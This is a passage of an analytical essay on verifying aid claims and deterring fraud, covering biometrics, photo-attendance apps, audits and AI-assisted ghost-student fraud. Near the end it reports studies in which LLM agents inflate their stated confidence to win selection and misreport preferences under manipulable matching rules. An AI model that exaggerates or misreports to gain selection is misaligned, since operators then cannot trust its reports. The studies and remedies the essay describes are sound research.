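The most important difference between the two states is probably how they treated people who could not pass the check. These people still got paid in Andhra Pradesh but could lose their grain in Jharkhand. The Jharkhand lottery cannot show how many people a more generous exception would have protected, or how much theft it would have allowed.

The type of theft also mattered. The Indian economist Reetika Khera distinguishes identity fraud, in which someone collects another person's benefit, from quantity fraud, in which the right person gets less than they are due. A fingerprint check stops an official from secretly collecting a villager's wages, but it cannot stop a dealer from scanning a customer's finger, recording 25 kilograms of grain and handing over 22.

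Andhra Pradesh also changed who handed over the money, while in Jharkhand the same ration dealers continued to weigh the grain. The check there added a task for customers without removing the person best placed to steal. The Andhra Pradesh device also read the fingerprint record from the card, but Jharkhand's machines had to contact Aadhaar's servers, which is difficult in villages with a poor mobile signal.

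An agency copying the Andhra Pradesh system should expect similar results only where officials steal by using other people's names. It should also let people without cards collect aid, and audit those payments, because the remaining ghost recipients will be among them.

### Photographs as proof of work

India's rural employment scheme later tried to verify work with photographs. Supervisors used a mobile app to take a time-stamped, geotagged picture of the workers each morning and afternoon. The government introduced the app in 2021 and soon made it compulsory at most worksites.

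In a letter of 8 July 2025, the rural development ministry told the states that the attendance app was being "misused or manipulated" in at least seven ways, according to Down To Earth's *Rural ministry backtracks on digital-first attendance system for MGNREGS workers* (2025). Supervisors had uploaded irrelevant pictures, photographed old photographs and used one picture for several attendance lists. The number or sex of the people in a picture did not always match the list, and the afternoon picture often showed different workers or was missing. The app was supposed to block the next day's attendance if the afternoon picture was missing, but supervisors got round this by deleting and reinstalling the app.

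The ministry ordered local staff to check every photograph by hand. It also planned to pay workers for half a day if only one picture was uploaded, and nothing if none was. This penalises the wrong person, because a labourer who digs all day could lose half a day's wages if the supervisor forgets to take a picture, while a supervisor who invents workers need only upload two. The Wire's *Two Photos or No Pay* (2025) criticises the ministry for tightening rules that many already considered unfair, after years of complaints that the app was faulty and excluded workers.

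Three weeks after the letter, the ministry told parliament that there were no reported discrepancies between the app and the paper attendance lists, and that it knew of no one who had lost work or wages because of the app (Ministry of Rural Development's *Discrepancies in NMMS App* (2025)). It noted that supervisors could record attendance offline and that local officials could grant exemptions. The answer was misleading, because the ministry already knew that many photographs did not match the attendance they were supposed to prove. It may still be literally true, since a supervisor who invents workers can enter the same false names in both places. The ministry counted only 95 complaints on the central grievance portal, but this is weak evidence that few workers had lost wages, because labourers can also complain elsewhere.

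A new employment scheme replaced the old one on 1 July 2026 and kept the app. That month the government said it would use AI to identify possible irregularities but leave decisions to people (Hindustan Times' *AI to drive planning, audits, fraud detection under VB-G RAM G* (2026)). In August officials reported suspected irregularities in one part of Rajasthan's Jaisalmer district. Webindia123's *Over 2 lakh cases of photo duplication detected in Rajasthan's Jaisalmer district* (2026) reports more than 200,000 duplicated photographs in the district. A reused photograph proves that the attendance record is unreliable, but some of the people listed may still have worked.

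By October the fraud had apparently moved from the photographs to the app itself. Jairam Ramesh, a leader of the opposition Congress party, publicised a media report that supervisors were using a copy of the official app to mark mass attendance from pictures stored on their phones (The New Indian Express' *Attacking poor's rights while invoking Lord Ram* (2026)). Later that month the rural development minister launched a more secure version, built with help from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (Odisha Diary's *Shri Shivraj Singh Chouhan Launches Enhanced NMMS App Version* (2026)). In November Ramesh alleged that cloned apps had been used to fake attendance in two districts of Uttar Pradesh (Webindia123's *How much sin BJP left to commit in name of Ram?* (2026)). These are a political opponent's allegations, and the Uttar Pradesh cases may predate the new version.

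A cloned app can defeat any check that runs on the phone. The ministry had already added a test for blinking, which should expose a photograph of a photograph, but a cloned app can skip the test and report that the worker blinked. The server has to verify that the app is genuine and the phone is unaltered. Even then, the supervisor chooses where to point the phone. A surprise visit by someone from outside the village would be harder to fake.

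### Kenyans in the refugee database

Identity checks can also exclude people when the match is correct. The Dadaab refugee camps opened in eastern Kenya in 1991 for people fleeing war in Somalia. During later droughts, Kenyan citizens living nearby, most of them ethnic Somalis, registered as refugees to get food, schooling and health care. Many were children whose parents enrolled them.

When these children turned 18 and applied for national identity cards, officials found their fingerprints in the refugee database and turned them away. Haki na Sheria, a legal-aid organisation in the region, has estimated that this affected about 40,000 people. Without the card, a Kenyan cannot vote, open a bank account or get most formal jobs, and risks detention at police checkpoints. The government has held hearings to establish who is a citizen, but many people have waited for years.

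The software had correctly matched the fingerprints in the two systems. Officials wrongly treated a refugee registration as proof that the applicant was foreign, when it proved only that someone had once registered the child for aid. Some of the families did make a false claim and gained a few years of rations, but their children, who had made no claim themselves, lost most of the rights of citizenship. The penalty also cannot deter people who do not know that the databases will one day be compared.

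### What a fingerprint does not prove

A successful biometric check shows that a person exists and is on the list only once, but not that they are in need, were chosen fairly or will keep the aid.

| Problem on the list | Enrolment with deduplication | Fingerprint check at payment |
|---|---|---|
| One person under two names | Catches it | Misses it, because the finger fits both records |
| Invented adult | Catches it unless a stand-in enrols | Catches it unless the stand-in returns each time |
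| Person who has died or left | Misses it | Catches it |
| Villager whose wages an official collects in secret | Misses it | Catches it |
| Invented baby | Usually misses it, because babies' fingerprints are unreliable | Misses it if a parent collects for the household |
| Comfortable family that paid a bribe | Misses it | Misses it |
| Hungry family that an elder left out | Misses it | Misses it |
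| Family that hands over half its money afterwards | Misses it | Misses it |

Identity checks still make ghosts more expensive. A camp manager who could once invent names now has to find a living person who is not yet registered and pay them to enrol. If recipients must also scan a finger each month, the manager has to pay the stand-in every month. A ghost worth $100 a month is still profitable if the stand-in charges $10, but organising 500 stand-ins and keeping them quiet is much harder than inventing 500 names.

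Four years after Uganda's biometric recount of refugees, registration workers were still adding false births to families. In Somalia, gatekeepers take aid money from real, registered families after it arrives. WFP (2024), responding to an internal audit of its work there, acknowledged that it needed new controls against misappropriation, including after delivery. Checks on documents alone are even weaker, because an online applicant can submit a real person's stolen details.

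Secure payments may also move corruption to an earlier stage. If nobody can skim a pension, a place on the pension list is worth more, and an official can demand a larger bribe for it. Muralidharan and colleagues looked for this in Andhra Pradesh. The share of new pensioners who reported paying to get on the list was 5.5 percentage points lower in the smartcard areas, but they had data on only a few hundred people, and the difference could be due to chance. The result is mildly reassuring about that programme, but it is weak evidence about places where officials have more control over who qualifies.

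### The data-protection objection

People cannot change their fingerprints if the data is stolen, and refugees may be fleeing the government that would most like to have that data. In June 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that UNHCR had collected data on Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, and that the Bangladeshi government had passed it to Myanmar, the country they had fled, so that Myanmar could assess them for return. Bangladesh had submitted at least 830,000 names, along with biometric and other data. Of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed, 23 said UNHCR staff had told them only that they needed to register to get aid.

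UNHCR replied that it had explained the purpose, asked families separately for permission to share their data and told them that refusing would not affect their aid. Agencies more generally argue that registration gives people who have lost their papers proof of who they are, and that donors will not keep funding aid based on lists nobody can check. These benefits are real. The interviews are also too few to show how most refugees understood the request to share their data. But consent means little when a hungry family gives it to the organisation that feeds them, even if they are told they can refuse, and an agency cannot guarantee what a host government will do with the data.

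People who profit from unchecked lists can also raise the privacy objection. In June 2019 WFP suspended part of its aid in Yemen's capital because the Houthi authorities had refused biometric registration. The Houthis objected to a foreign agency controlling the data, while WFP wanted to stop food being diverted. They reached an agreement that August. An allocator can address the objection, whoever raises it, by collecting less data and having an independent body hold it, and then see whether the authorities still refuse.

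How much data an agency needs depends on which check it wants. Verification can work without a central database, since the card can carry the only copy of the fingerprint. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2019 policy favours this approach. A thief who breaks into its offices, or a government that demands its files, would not find the prints there. Deduplication requires the agency to keep fingerprint templates to compare with each new applicant's. It can store them separately from names and addresses, but anyone who has the templates and a suspect's fingerprint can still find out whether that person registered.

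An agency therefore has to judge whether duplicates cost enough to justify a central database. In Uganda's recount, proven duplicates explained very little of the gap. If most false names belong to absent or invented people, checking cards at each payment would catch more of them than searching for duplicates, and would put refugees at less risk.

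## How many claims must be checked in person, and who should check them?

A fingerprint can confirm a farmer's identity, but somebody has to visit the farm to find out whether the harvest failed. Visits are slow and expensive, so an agency has to choose which claims to check, a problem that economists call costly verification. If inspectors are honest and never make mistakes, the agency needs to check at most one claim for each item it gives out. Real inspectors miss things, take bribes and depend on the people they inspect, so agencies need many more visits.

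### One favoured claimant

Suppose an agency has one mobile clinic that several districts want. Each district knows how much good the clinic would do there, on a scale from 0 to 100. The agency can learn this only by sending an inspector, which costs the equivalent of 8 points. If the agency believed every claim, all the districts would claim 100. It could instead inspect the district with the highest claim and refuse it the clinic if it lied. No district would gain by lying, but the agency would pay for an inspection every time.

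Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, proved that the agency does best by choosing one district in advance as the favoured claimant. It then takes these steps:

1. It subtracts the checking cost from the need that each of the other districts reports.
2. If none of the results exceeds a threshold, it gives the clinic to the favoured district and checks nobody.
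3. Otherwise it checks the district with the highest claim after subtracting the checking cost, which may be the favoured district. If the claim is true, that district gets the clinic. If it is false, another district does.

No district can do better by lying. If an ordinary district has the highest claim because it exaggerated, it is inspected and loses the clinic. If the other claims are low, the favoured district gets the clinic whatever it claims. Otherwise, it has to pass a check.

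To set the threshold, the agency finds the cutoff *t*\* at which checking is just worth its cost. If *t* is the favoured district's need and *c* the cost of checking it, the cutoff solves

E(*t*) = E(max{*t*, *t*\*}) − *c*,

where E means the average, and the threshold is *t*\* − *c*. The left side is the good the clinic does on average if the favoured district gets it unchecked. The right side is what the agency can expect from a check when the neediest other district has a need of *t*\*.

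If needs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the left side is 50. Compared with another district whose need is 40, the favoured district has a 40 percent chance of needing the clinic less and a 60 percent chance of needing it more, in which case its average need is 70. Serving the needier of the two does 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 70 = 58 points of good on average, or 50 after subtracting 8 for the check. The cutoff is therefore 40 and the threshold is 32. Ben-Porath and colleagues also give an equivalent formula, which here reduces to *t*\*²/200 = *c*, and 40²/200 = 8.

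With two districts, the rule saves two inspections in five:

| Rule | Average need served | Average cost of checks | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the clinic to either district unchecked | 50.0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Always check the higher claim | 66.7 | 8.0 | 58.7 |
| Favour one district, with a threshold of 32 | 65.6 | 4.8 | 60.8 |

The saving shrinks as the number of claimants grows. With ten districts, the chance that the other nine all have a need below 40 is about 1 in 3,800, so the agency almost always pays for one inspection. But it never needs a second, even with a hundred districts. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (2024) summarises a later extension to several identical items, in which the allocator names as many favoured claimants as there are items.

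The favoured district sometimes gets the clinic when another district needs it more, which happens 8 percent of the time in the two-district example. If the districts look alike to the agency, it can at least choose the favoured one by lot.

If the districts differ, the agency should favour the one with the highest threshold, which tends to have high expected need or be expensive to inspect. If reaching a mountain district costs 18 points, its cutoff is 60 and its threshold 42, so it becomes the favoured claimant. As Ben-Porath and colleagues point out, this gives every claimant a reason to make itself harder to check. An official who withholds a register or refuses travel permits raises the cost of inspection, which would improve the district's chance of being favoured. An agency can avoid this by counting only costs that nobody chose, such as those due to distance.

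In this basic version, a liar loses only the clinic. If the agency can also impose a penalty worth four times the item, and all claimants value the item equally, it can carry out one in five of the checks and still deter lying. The deterrence condition gives the same 20 percent for a $100 ration and a $400 penalty.

### When the inspector is wrong or corrupt

The theory assumes that inspections reveal the exact truth and that inspectors report it. Ben-Porath and colleagues showed that if inspectors make only rare mistakes, a slightly altered version of the rule works nearly as well. If inspections reveal nothing, the agency should skip them and give the item to whoever is likely to need it most. Between those extremes the problem is harder. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) studied people who report their own performance and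 also found that imperfect checks made honest reporting much harder to secure.

A corrupt inspector does more damage than a careless one. Under the favoured-claimant rule, an ordinary district with a need of 10 gets nothing if it reports truthfully. If false claims carry no penalty, it can expect to gain by claiming 100 even when inspectors pass only one false claim in fifty. If a bribe almost always gets a false claim passed, every district will claim 100 and the clinic will go to one that pays the bribe.

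### Announced audits in Java

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether audits work when officials and auditors may both be corrupt. The experiment covered 608 villages in Java that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel, using grants that averaged about $8,800. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 percent of such projects. In randomly chosen areas, villages were told before construction started that the agency would certainly audit them and read out its findings at an open village meeting. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, reports in its summary *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* that people often considered the agency itself corrupt.

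Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much material it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Because some sand always blows away or sinks, the team also built four short test roads to measure normal losses. The missing money was the difference between what a village said it spent and what the road should have cost.

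Missing money averaged 19.2 percent of spending in villages that were promised an audit, compared with 27.7 percent in villages that were not. The estimated reduction ranged from 4.8 to 9.1 percentage points depending on the method, and some of these estimates could be due to chance. The audits cost $335 per village and reduced theft by an estimated $468, so they were probably worthwhile even before counting the benefit of a longer-lasting road.

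Even when villages were certain to be audited, almost a fifth of the money was unaccounted for, mainly because audits seldom produced proof of theft. Auditors reported problems in 90 percent of villages, but most were procedural, such as a missing receipt or an informal tender, so the chance of a penalty stayed low. In audited villages whose head faced an election within two years, and so had more to lose from a bad report read out in public, missing spending fell to about 6 percent.

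Some officials may have switched to benefits that the auditors did not examine. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in others; the average for all households was 30 percent. Olken could not rule out that officials hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard. But favouritism is the likelier explanation, because people with many social ties, who should also have been easy to trust, did not gain jobs in the same way.

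### Neighbours as checkers

Villagers can see whether a truck delivered the gravel, and they lose if the road is bad. Olken therefore tested monitoring by villagers as well as by auditors. In some villages, the research team distributed 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings at which officials explained their spending. In others, it also attached an anonymous comment form to each invitation, and a team member read a summary of the replies aloud.

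Invitations alone raised attendance by about 40 percent, but neither method reduced missing money by more than about three percentage points on average, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The invitations did cut missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points. Workers had a personal reason to complain about unpaid wages, whereas the whole village shared the loss from missing rock, so each person could leave the complaint to somebody else.

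The comment forms reduced missing money only when children carried them home from school, by roughly five to nine percentage points. When neighbourhood heads handed out the forms, missing money did not fall, yet the comments were more favourable than those on forms sent through schools. The heads had apparently given the forms to people who would praise the project. An aid agency that asks a camp manager to choose which residents it interviews should expect similarly favourable answers.

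*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a reanalysis of Olken's study, found that the invitations and forms substantially reduced missing money in villages without a promised audit. The effect disappeared in villages that expected auditors. If this is right, villagers left the monitoring to the auditors, and the invitations and forms were more useful without an audit than Olken's small average effects suggest. But dividing the villages into smaller groups after the experiment makes chance findings more likely, so the result needs to be tested in a new trial.

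Food rations are more like wages than roads, because each family knows what it should have received and loses out if somebody takes it. Olken suggested that subsidised food was a good candidate for monitoring by recipients. That suggestion suits Java better than a Somali camp, where a family that complains can lose its place on the list.

Asking neighbours who is poorest is harder than asking them about their own wages, because they may want to help a relative. An agency can pay them for accuracy. Suppose it asks a neighbour to estimate the chance, *r*, that a family is poor, visits some of the families, and pays $5 × (1 − (*r* − *o*)²), where *o* is 1 if the visit shows the family is poor and 0 if not. A neighbour who thinks the chance is 80 percent expects $4.20 for saying so, $4.00 for saying 100 percent and $3.75 for saying 50 percent, so the honest answer has the highest expected payment.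 Economists call such a formula a proper scoring rule, and Meir and colleagues used rules of this type to encourage honest reports when checks are imperfect.

The payments have to be large compared with the benefit. Suppose the neighbour thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that a cousin is poor, but reports 100 percent. The neighbour expects to lose $3.20 if the agency is certain to visit the cousin, and 32 cents if it visits one family in ten. A false report that raised the cousin's chance of a $100 ration by just one percentage point would be worth $1 to the cousin. To cancel that gain, the agency would have to raise the top payment from $5 to about $16.

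As Björkegren and colleagues note, Hussam and colleagues (2017) estimated people's ability as entrepreneurs from peer reports, with incentives to tell the truth. Neighbours may be less candid about poverty when food depends on their answers. An agency that pays for accuracy must also check some reports in person, so peer reports can help it choose where to send inspectors but cannot replace them.

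### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In many industries, a company hires the auditor who judges it. The Indian state of Gujarat required polluting factories to hire their own auditors, and factory owners, auditors and officials all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. A typical audit cost the factory about 24,000 rupees, but visiting a textile plant three times and testing all the samples would have cost around 40,000, and some auditors had evidently not taken the samples.

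Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system that changed the auditors' incentives in several ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
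- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to do this. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest factories.

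Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. The changes probably depended on one another. If a factory could still choose its auditor, auditors known for leniency would keep getting work. If nobody repeated the readings, the factory could bribe the auditor it was assigned. The experiment also lasted only two years, so factories and auditors had little time to find ways around the changes.

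Aid agencies often ask a partner organisation to report on its own distributions, which gives the partner even more control over the evidence than the factories had. Under the Gujarat system, the agency would instead pay a randomly chosen outside monitor to visit the sites and send a second person to a fifth of them.

### Rules that an inspector can enforce

The eligibility rule also affects how easily an inspector can expose a dishonest official. *Targeting with Agents* (Niehaus, Atanassova et al., 2013) showed that adding poverty criteria can make targeting worse when the official who applies them is corrupt. Extra criteria identify poor families more accurately if applied honestly, but they make it harder to prove that the official broke the rules.

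Suppose an official can sell a place on the list for $20, an inspector examines 30 percent of decisions, and the fine for a proven breach is $100. If the rule excludes anyone with a tractor, the inspector might prove four breaches in five. The expected fine is then $24, so the official refuses the bribe. If the rule adds up points for 12 characteristics, some of which change from month to month, the inspector might prove only one breach in five. The expected fine drops to $6, and the official sells the place. The points rule measures need more accurately, but that matters little if the official doesn't follow it.

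*Targeting with Agents* examines data on the cards that entitle poor Indian households to benefits. It reports that less eligible households paid larger bribes and were less likely to hold a card, as the official rules would imply, but both effects were weak and violations were widespread. This supports the assumption that officials can ignore complicated rules, although the data do not come from a test of simple rules against complicated ones. However, simple rules exclude some poor families that a longer formula would include. An agency that cannot check its officials should probably accept those exclusions.

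### How American monitors missed the diversion in Ethiopia

Between October 2021 and June 2023, the US government funded 15 emergency food programmes in Ethiopia worth more than $1.4 billion. Three officials in the aid agency's humanitarian bureau managed them all, along with other work. One was responsible for almost $1 billion of the food aid and for 30 other awards. According to the USAID Office of Inspector General's *Emergency Food Assistance in Ethiopia* (2025), the bureau monitored the food mainly through video or phone meetings every two weeks with WFP and Catholic Relief Services, which it paid to deliver most of the food.

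The organisations decided what to raise at these meetings. One official said the meetings gave staff "rose-colored glasses", and another admitted that the bureau did little to verify the reports. The bureau's guidance recommended comparing partners' information with other sources, making virtual site visits and hiring outside monitors. Staff made no virtual visits, because internet and phone connections in Tigray were too poor. Officials never seriously considered outside monitors, partly because they expected a contract to take too long. American staff resumed regular visits to Tigray in February 2023 and found the widespread diversion in March.

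The bureau had knowingly accepted some of this risk. In September 2021, fearing famine, it adopted a "no regrets" approach of sending more aid even though it could not monitor that aid properly. The theory of costly verification partly supports this approach. In the clinic example, if an inspection costs 50 points or more, the agency should never inspect. But the theory assumes that a clinic does some good in whichever district gets it, whereas grain that a mill grinds for an army does nothing for the hungry families on the list. The bureau also had options between full inspection and none. It did not join an existing contract for outside monitors until July 2023, about four months after the scandal.

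*Internal Audit of WFP Operations in Ethiopia* (WFP Office of the Inspector General, 2023), which did not cover Tigray, found that WFP took its beneficiary numbers from the government and could not verify individual recipients. Monitors covered 34 percent of the 2,735 sites active in 2022. In the Somali region, where WFP had hired outside monitors, coverage reached 86 percent. The auditors saw no general food distribution during more than two weeks in Ethiopia in November 2022, because the government set the calendar and had scheduled none.

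An agency needs far fewer visits to discover that diversion is common than to deter it everywhere. If officials were stealing at one site in ten, and a visit always revealed it, 30 visits to randomly chosen sites would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one case. If a visit revealed theft only half the time, the agency would need 59 visits for a 95 percent chance. A small team could make these visits in a few months if they could travel and nobody warned the sites.

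To deter theft when the penalty is four times the value of the stolen food, every site manager must face at least a 20 percent chance of detection. If a visit always revealed any theft, monitors would have to visit 547 of the 2,735 sites in each round of distribution. They would have to visit twice as many if visits revealed theft only half the time. Where penalties are rare, no realistic number of visits would deter theft.

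### What a remote AI auditor could replace

An AI system could have done much of the reading that the three American officials had no time for, comparing every partner report with shipping records, market prices and earlier reports and listing the contradictions. Olken's data suggest that such work would be useful. The share of money missing was 5.5 percentage points lower in villages whose paperwork the auditors rated one standard deviation better, while the same auditors' ratings of the road itself did not predict missing money. However, those auditors had gone to the villages to examine the records, and poor paperwork rarely proved theft.

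The thieves in Java also hid their theft where a remote auditor would struggle to find it. Reported prices were almost exactly right, and nearly all the missing money came from overstated quantities of materials and labour. Anyone with a price list can spot an inflated price, but the engineers had to dig up part of the road to measure how much rock it contained. If agencies check documents more thoroughly, officials will probably make the documents agree with one another.

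| Task | What a remote system can do | What still requires a person on site |
|---|---|---|
| Checking records | Read every receipt, list and delivery note | Finding out whether the goods arrived |
| Asking recipients | Phone a random sample of families | Reaching people without phones, or who fear that someone is listening |
| Judging need | Estimate which households are probably poor | Seeing the house, the food store and the children |
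| Choosing sites | Pick sites at random and reveal them on the day | Getting past a checkpoint or a locked warehouse |
| Checking inspectors | Compare two inspectors' reports and assign each at random | Making the second visit |

The system would also depend on whoever supplied its data. In Ethiopia, a model that read every report from WFP and Catholic Relief Services would have had more time than the American officials but largely the same information. If both organisations had taken their figures from the same government list, their reports could agree and both be wrong.

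A remote system can make visits more productive by sending inspectors to the sites with the most contradictions. The agency should still choose some sites at random, both to measure how much theft the system misses and to give staff at sites with perfect paperwork a reason to expect a visit.

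## What changes when claimants and allocators use language models?

An agency's AI system may read claims that another AI system wrote. In the United States, thieves have used AI to apply for student aid under stolen names and then to do the fake students' coursework. Coursework used to be fairly good evidence that a real person had enrolled, because somebody had to spend hours on it.

### Ghost students

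The US government gives grants and loans to students who need help paying for college. Applicants report their finances on a form called the FAFSA, and colleges pass the money on. A ghost student is a stolen or invented identity that someone enrols to collect this aid. TechSpot's *"Ghost students" stole millions in federal aid* (2026) describes the steps that federal officials allege:

1. The thieves buy stolen personal data, usually about people who went straight from high school to work. The Education Department has no college record to compare with their applications.
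2. They file a FAFSA in the person's name and apply to universities and community colleges.
3. AI fills out the applications and completes coursework. In some cases it also makes it look as if someone is attending online classes.
4. The college keeps the money it is owed for tuition and fees, and sends the rest to a bank account that the thieves control. Dozens of Americans have opened accounts for this purpose.

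In October 2026 federal prosecutors announced the first charges in a nationwide investigation called Operation Ghostbusters. They accused five people in Nebraska, Virginia and New Jersey of conspiring with foreign nationals to steal a combined $2.9 million in apparently unrelated schemes, according to ABC News' *Feds charge 5 people as part of alleged sprawling 'ghost students' probe* (2026). The Nebraska defendant has pleaded not guilty.

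In November an FBI official said the bureau knew of 830,000 fraudulent aid accounts that had stolen more than $130 million, and had opened 47 investigations (ABC News' *'It's appalling': Feds ramp up investigations of 'ghost student' fraud* (2026)). In October, officials had called the accounts "potentially fraudulent", estimated losses of close to $130 million if every one proved fake, and said the FBI had so far identified $32 million in losses. The October statement is probably more reliable, because officials explained where the $130 million came from.

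Dividing $130 million among 830,000 accounts gives about $157 each. One defendant allegedly received more than 700 aid refunds worth about $1.44 million, or roughly $2,000 apiece. If that is a typical payment, only about one account in 13 received one.

Other official totals cover different periods and probably overlap. The Education Department's inspector general has uncovered more than $350 million in ghost-student fraud over five years, according to The Week's *‘Ghost students’ are stealing millions in student aid*. In 2025 the department found that it had wrongly paid out nearly $90 million, including more than $40 million to companies that used bots posing as students and more than $30 million to dead people.

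A ghost student, unlike a ghost on a food list, can leave a real person in debt. A Wisconsin man learned from an investigator that someone had enrolled him in college and applied for about $10,000 in loans in his name.

### How investigators found them

The inspector general's office spotted the fraud in the government's aid data. The FBI then traced the money to bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, and the authorities seized more than $750,000 in cryptocurrency. A prosecutor described the clues in general terms, as "unusual, suspicious patterns of behavior".

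One such pattern might be 700 students' refunds going to one person's accounts, since unrelated students would have no reason to send them there. In a separate case at one college, Fortune (2025) reported, more than 400 aid applications were linked to a handful of phone numbers. Both patterns appear only when someone compares applications, and each of the 400 could have looked perfect by itself. A shared number is only a reason to investigate further, because a shelter or school counsellor may lend a phone to many honest applicants.

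People also report fraud that the data may miss. According to court records, the Nebraska defendant's roommate turned him in after he allegedly tried to recruit the roommate.

### What a convincing file is worth

Student aid fraud is older than language models. A Detroit man pleaded guilty to a $16 million scheme that involved more than 1,000 fake students over a decade, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The scheme must have begun before AI could do coursework. AI mainly changes how many fake students a small group can create.

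Suppose a fake application pays $2,000 but succeeds only one time in 13, so it is worth about $154 on average. If a person spends 15 hours on the forms and coursework at $15 an hour, the application costs $225 and loses money. If a model does the same work for $5, the application makes about $149 on average, and would break even with a success rate of one in 400. Thieves can then send in huge numbers of applications and expect most of them to fail.

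The money still has to reach a real bank account. The Nebraska defendant allegedly sent as much as 70 percent of the proceeds to partners in Kenya, which would have left him at least $600 of a $2,000 refund. That is far more than the AI's work is likely to cost. Bank accounts and willing helpers are much harder to get in large numbers than essays, so checking them is a better way to find fraud.

A well-written file is now very weak evidence that an applicant is real. California officials identified nearly a third of the state's 2024 community college applicants as fraudulent, and an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) counted 1.2 million fraudulent applications. Suppose a third of applicants are fake, and 80 percent of real applicants but only 20 percent of fake ones submit a complete, well-written file. Then 11 percent of the well-written files are fake. If AI raises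 the share of fake applicants with such a file to 95 percent, 37 percent of the well-written files are fake, slightly more than the share of fakes among all applicants.

Rejecting anything that looks AI-written would be a bad response, because honest applicants also use language models, and those who have little schooling or are writing in a foreign language gain the most from them. Training allocation models to account for strategic behaviour doesn't solve the problem either, because applicants can use a language model to change a written answer with almost no effort.

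Colleges and the government have turned to checking applicants' identities. In June 2025 the Education Department began requiring first-time applicants for that summer's aid, about 125,000 people, to show a government identity document. Within a week of starting a nationwide identity check, it had found almost 150,000 suspect identities in current aid forms. California's community colleges adopted an AI platform to detect fake students, according to Fortune (2025). These checks target stolen identities, which AI cannot make genuine, but they can also block real students who lack the right documents or whom the software wrongly flags.

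### Agents that exaggerate to get selected

AI systems also compete with each other for scarce resources. In some systems, several models propose answers and a coordinator forwards only those with the highest stated confidence. A model that overstates its confidence can displace another, much as a district that exaggerates its hunger can receive food that would have gone elsewhere.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents exaggerate. Six agents, built on two small Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, competed to supply sources for 200 web queries, and a coordinator selected two of the six each time. The researchers kept each agent's source and evidence fixed and asked it to restate its confidence under different rewards. When selection was the only reward, agents raised their stated confidence by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to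 1, compared with a neutral request. Among eligible agents, 95.8 percent crossed the cutoff for selection.

The researchers then added a proper scoring rule, the type of formula that an agency could use to pay neighbours for honest estimates of who is poor. It reduced the average exaggeration to 0.07, but 51.6 percent of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff. The penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny, while the reward for crossing the cutoff comes all at once. If selection is worth *b* and the score has weight η, exaggerating by *d* to get selected pays whenever

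*b* > η*d*².

Suppose selection is worth 0.25, η is 1, and the cutoff is 0.60. An agent whose honest confidence is 0.55 loses about 0.0025 by claiming slightly more than 0.60, but gains 0.25 from being selected.

One remedy is to cancel the benefit of selection, so that only the score matters. Zhou and colleagues tested this with agents that chose their own reports but had a calculator showing the expected payoff of each option. Under the plain scoring rule, 75.3 percent crossed the cutoff, compared with 2.1 percent when the rule also cancelled the benefit. A more elaborate rule, which also charges each agent for the value it displaces and credits it when its source proves relevant, reduced this to 0.8 percent. However, it reproduced the honest selection for only 85.5 percent of queries, while the simpler correction did so for 92.5 percent. The tests without a calculator covered only the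 uncorrected rules, so it is unclear how well unaided agents would respond to the corrected ones.

Both corrected rules require checks on whether the agents' sources were relevant, including those of agents that were not selected. An operator can save money by checking each agent with a probability of 10 percent and counting each checked result ten times. Agents still do better on average by reporting honestly, but the variance of their payments is 15 to 30 times as high. With six agents, nobody is checked in about 53 percent of rounds (0.9<sup>6</sup>).

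This correction is promising for software agents, whose reward is often a credit that the operator sets. It would not work for food aid, because cancelling the benefit of selection would mean taking the food back. It also requires the operator to know what selection is worth. With a 5 percent error in that figure, the elaborate rule reproduced the honest selection 46.5 percent of the time and the simpler one about 15 percent.

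### Letting a model decide what to report

People can also ask a model to make their claims for them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as agents for people seeking jobs, high schools and nurseries. In each market, five applicants ranked five places, and every agent knew everyone's preferences. The researchers ran each combination of rule, model and market 100 times.

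Some rules give applicants no reason to lie. In a random serial dictatorship, applicants choose in an order drawn by lot. Language-model agents gave their true rankings 99 to 100 percent of the time under this rule, compared with 40 to 60 percent for people in earlier experiments. Under deferred acceptance, schools hold applicants provisionally until all the applications are in. With two sets of preferences from an earlier experiment on people, the agents were truthful 95 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for the people.

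The Boston rule, which the city once used for school admissions, rewards lying. Each school immediately and permanently accepts the applicants who rank it first. A family that ranks a popular nursery first and misses out may find its second choice already full, so listing the safer nursery first often works better. The agents misreported heavily under this rule, and those that did tended to get better places.

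The agents did not always understand the rules. Lying never helps under a rule called top trading cycles, but Gemini was typically truthful only 70 to 90 percent of the time.

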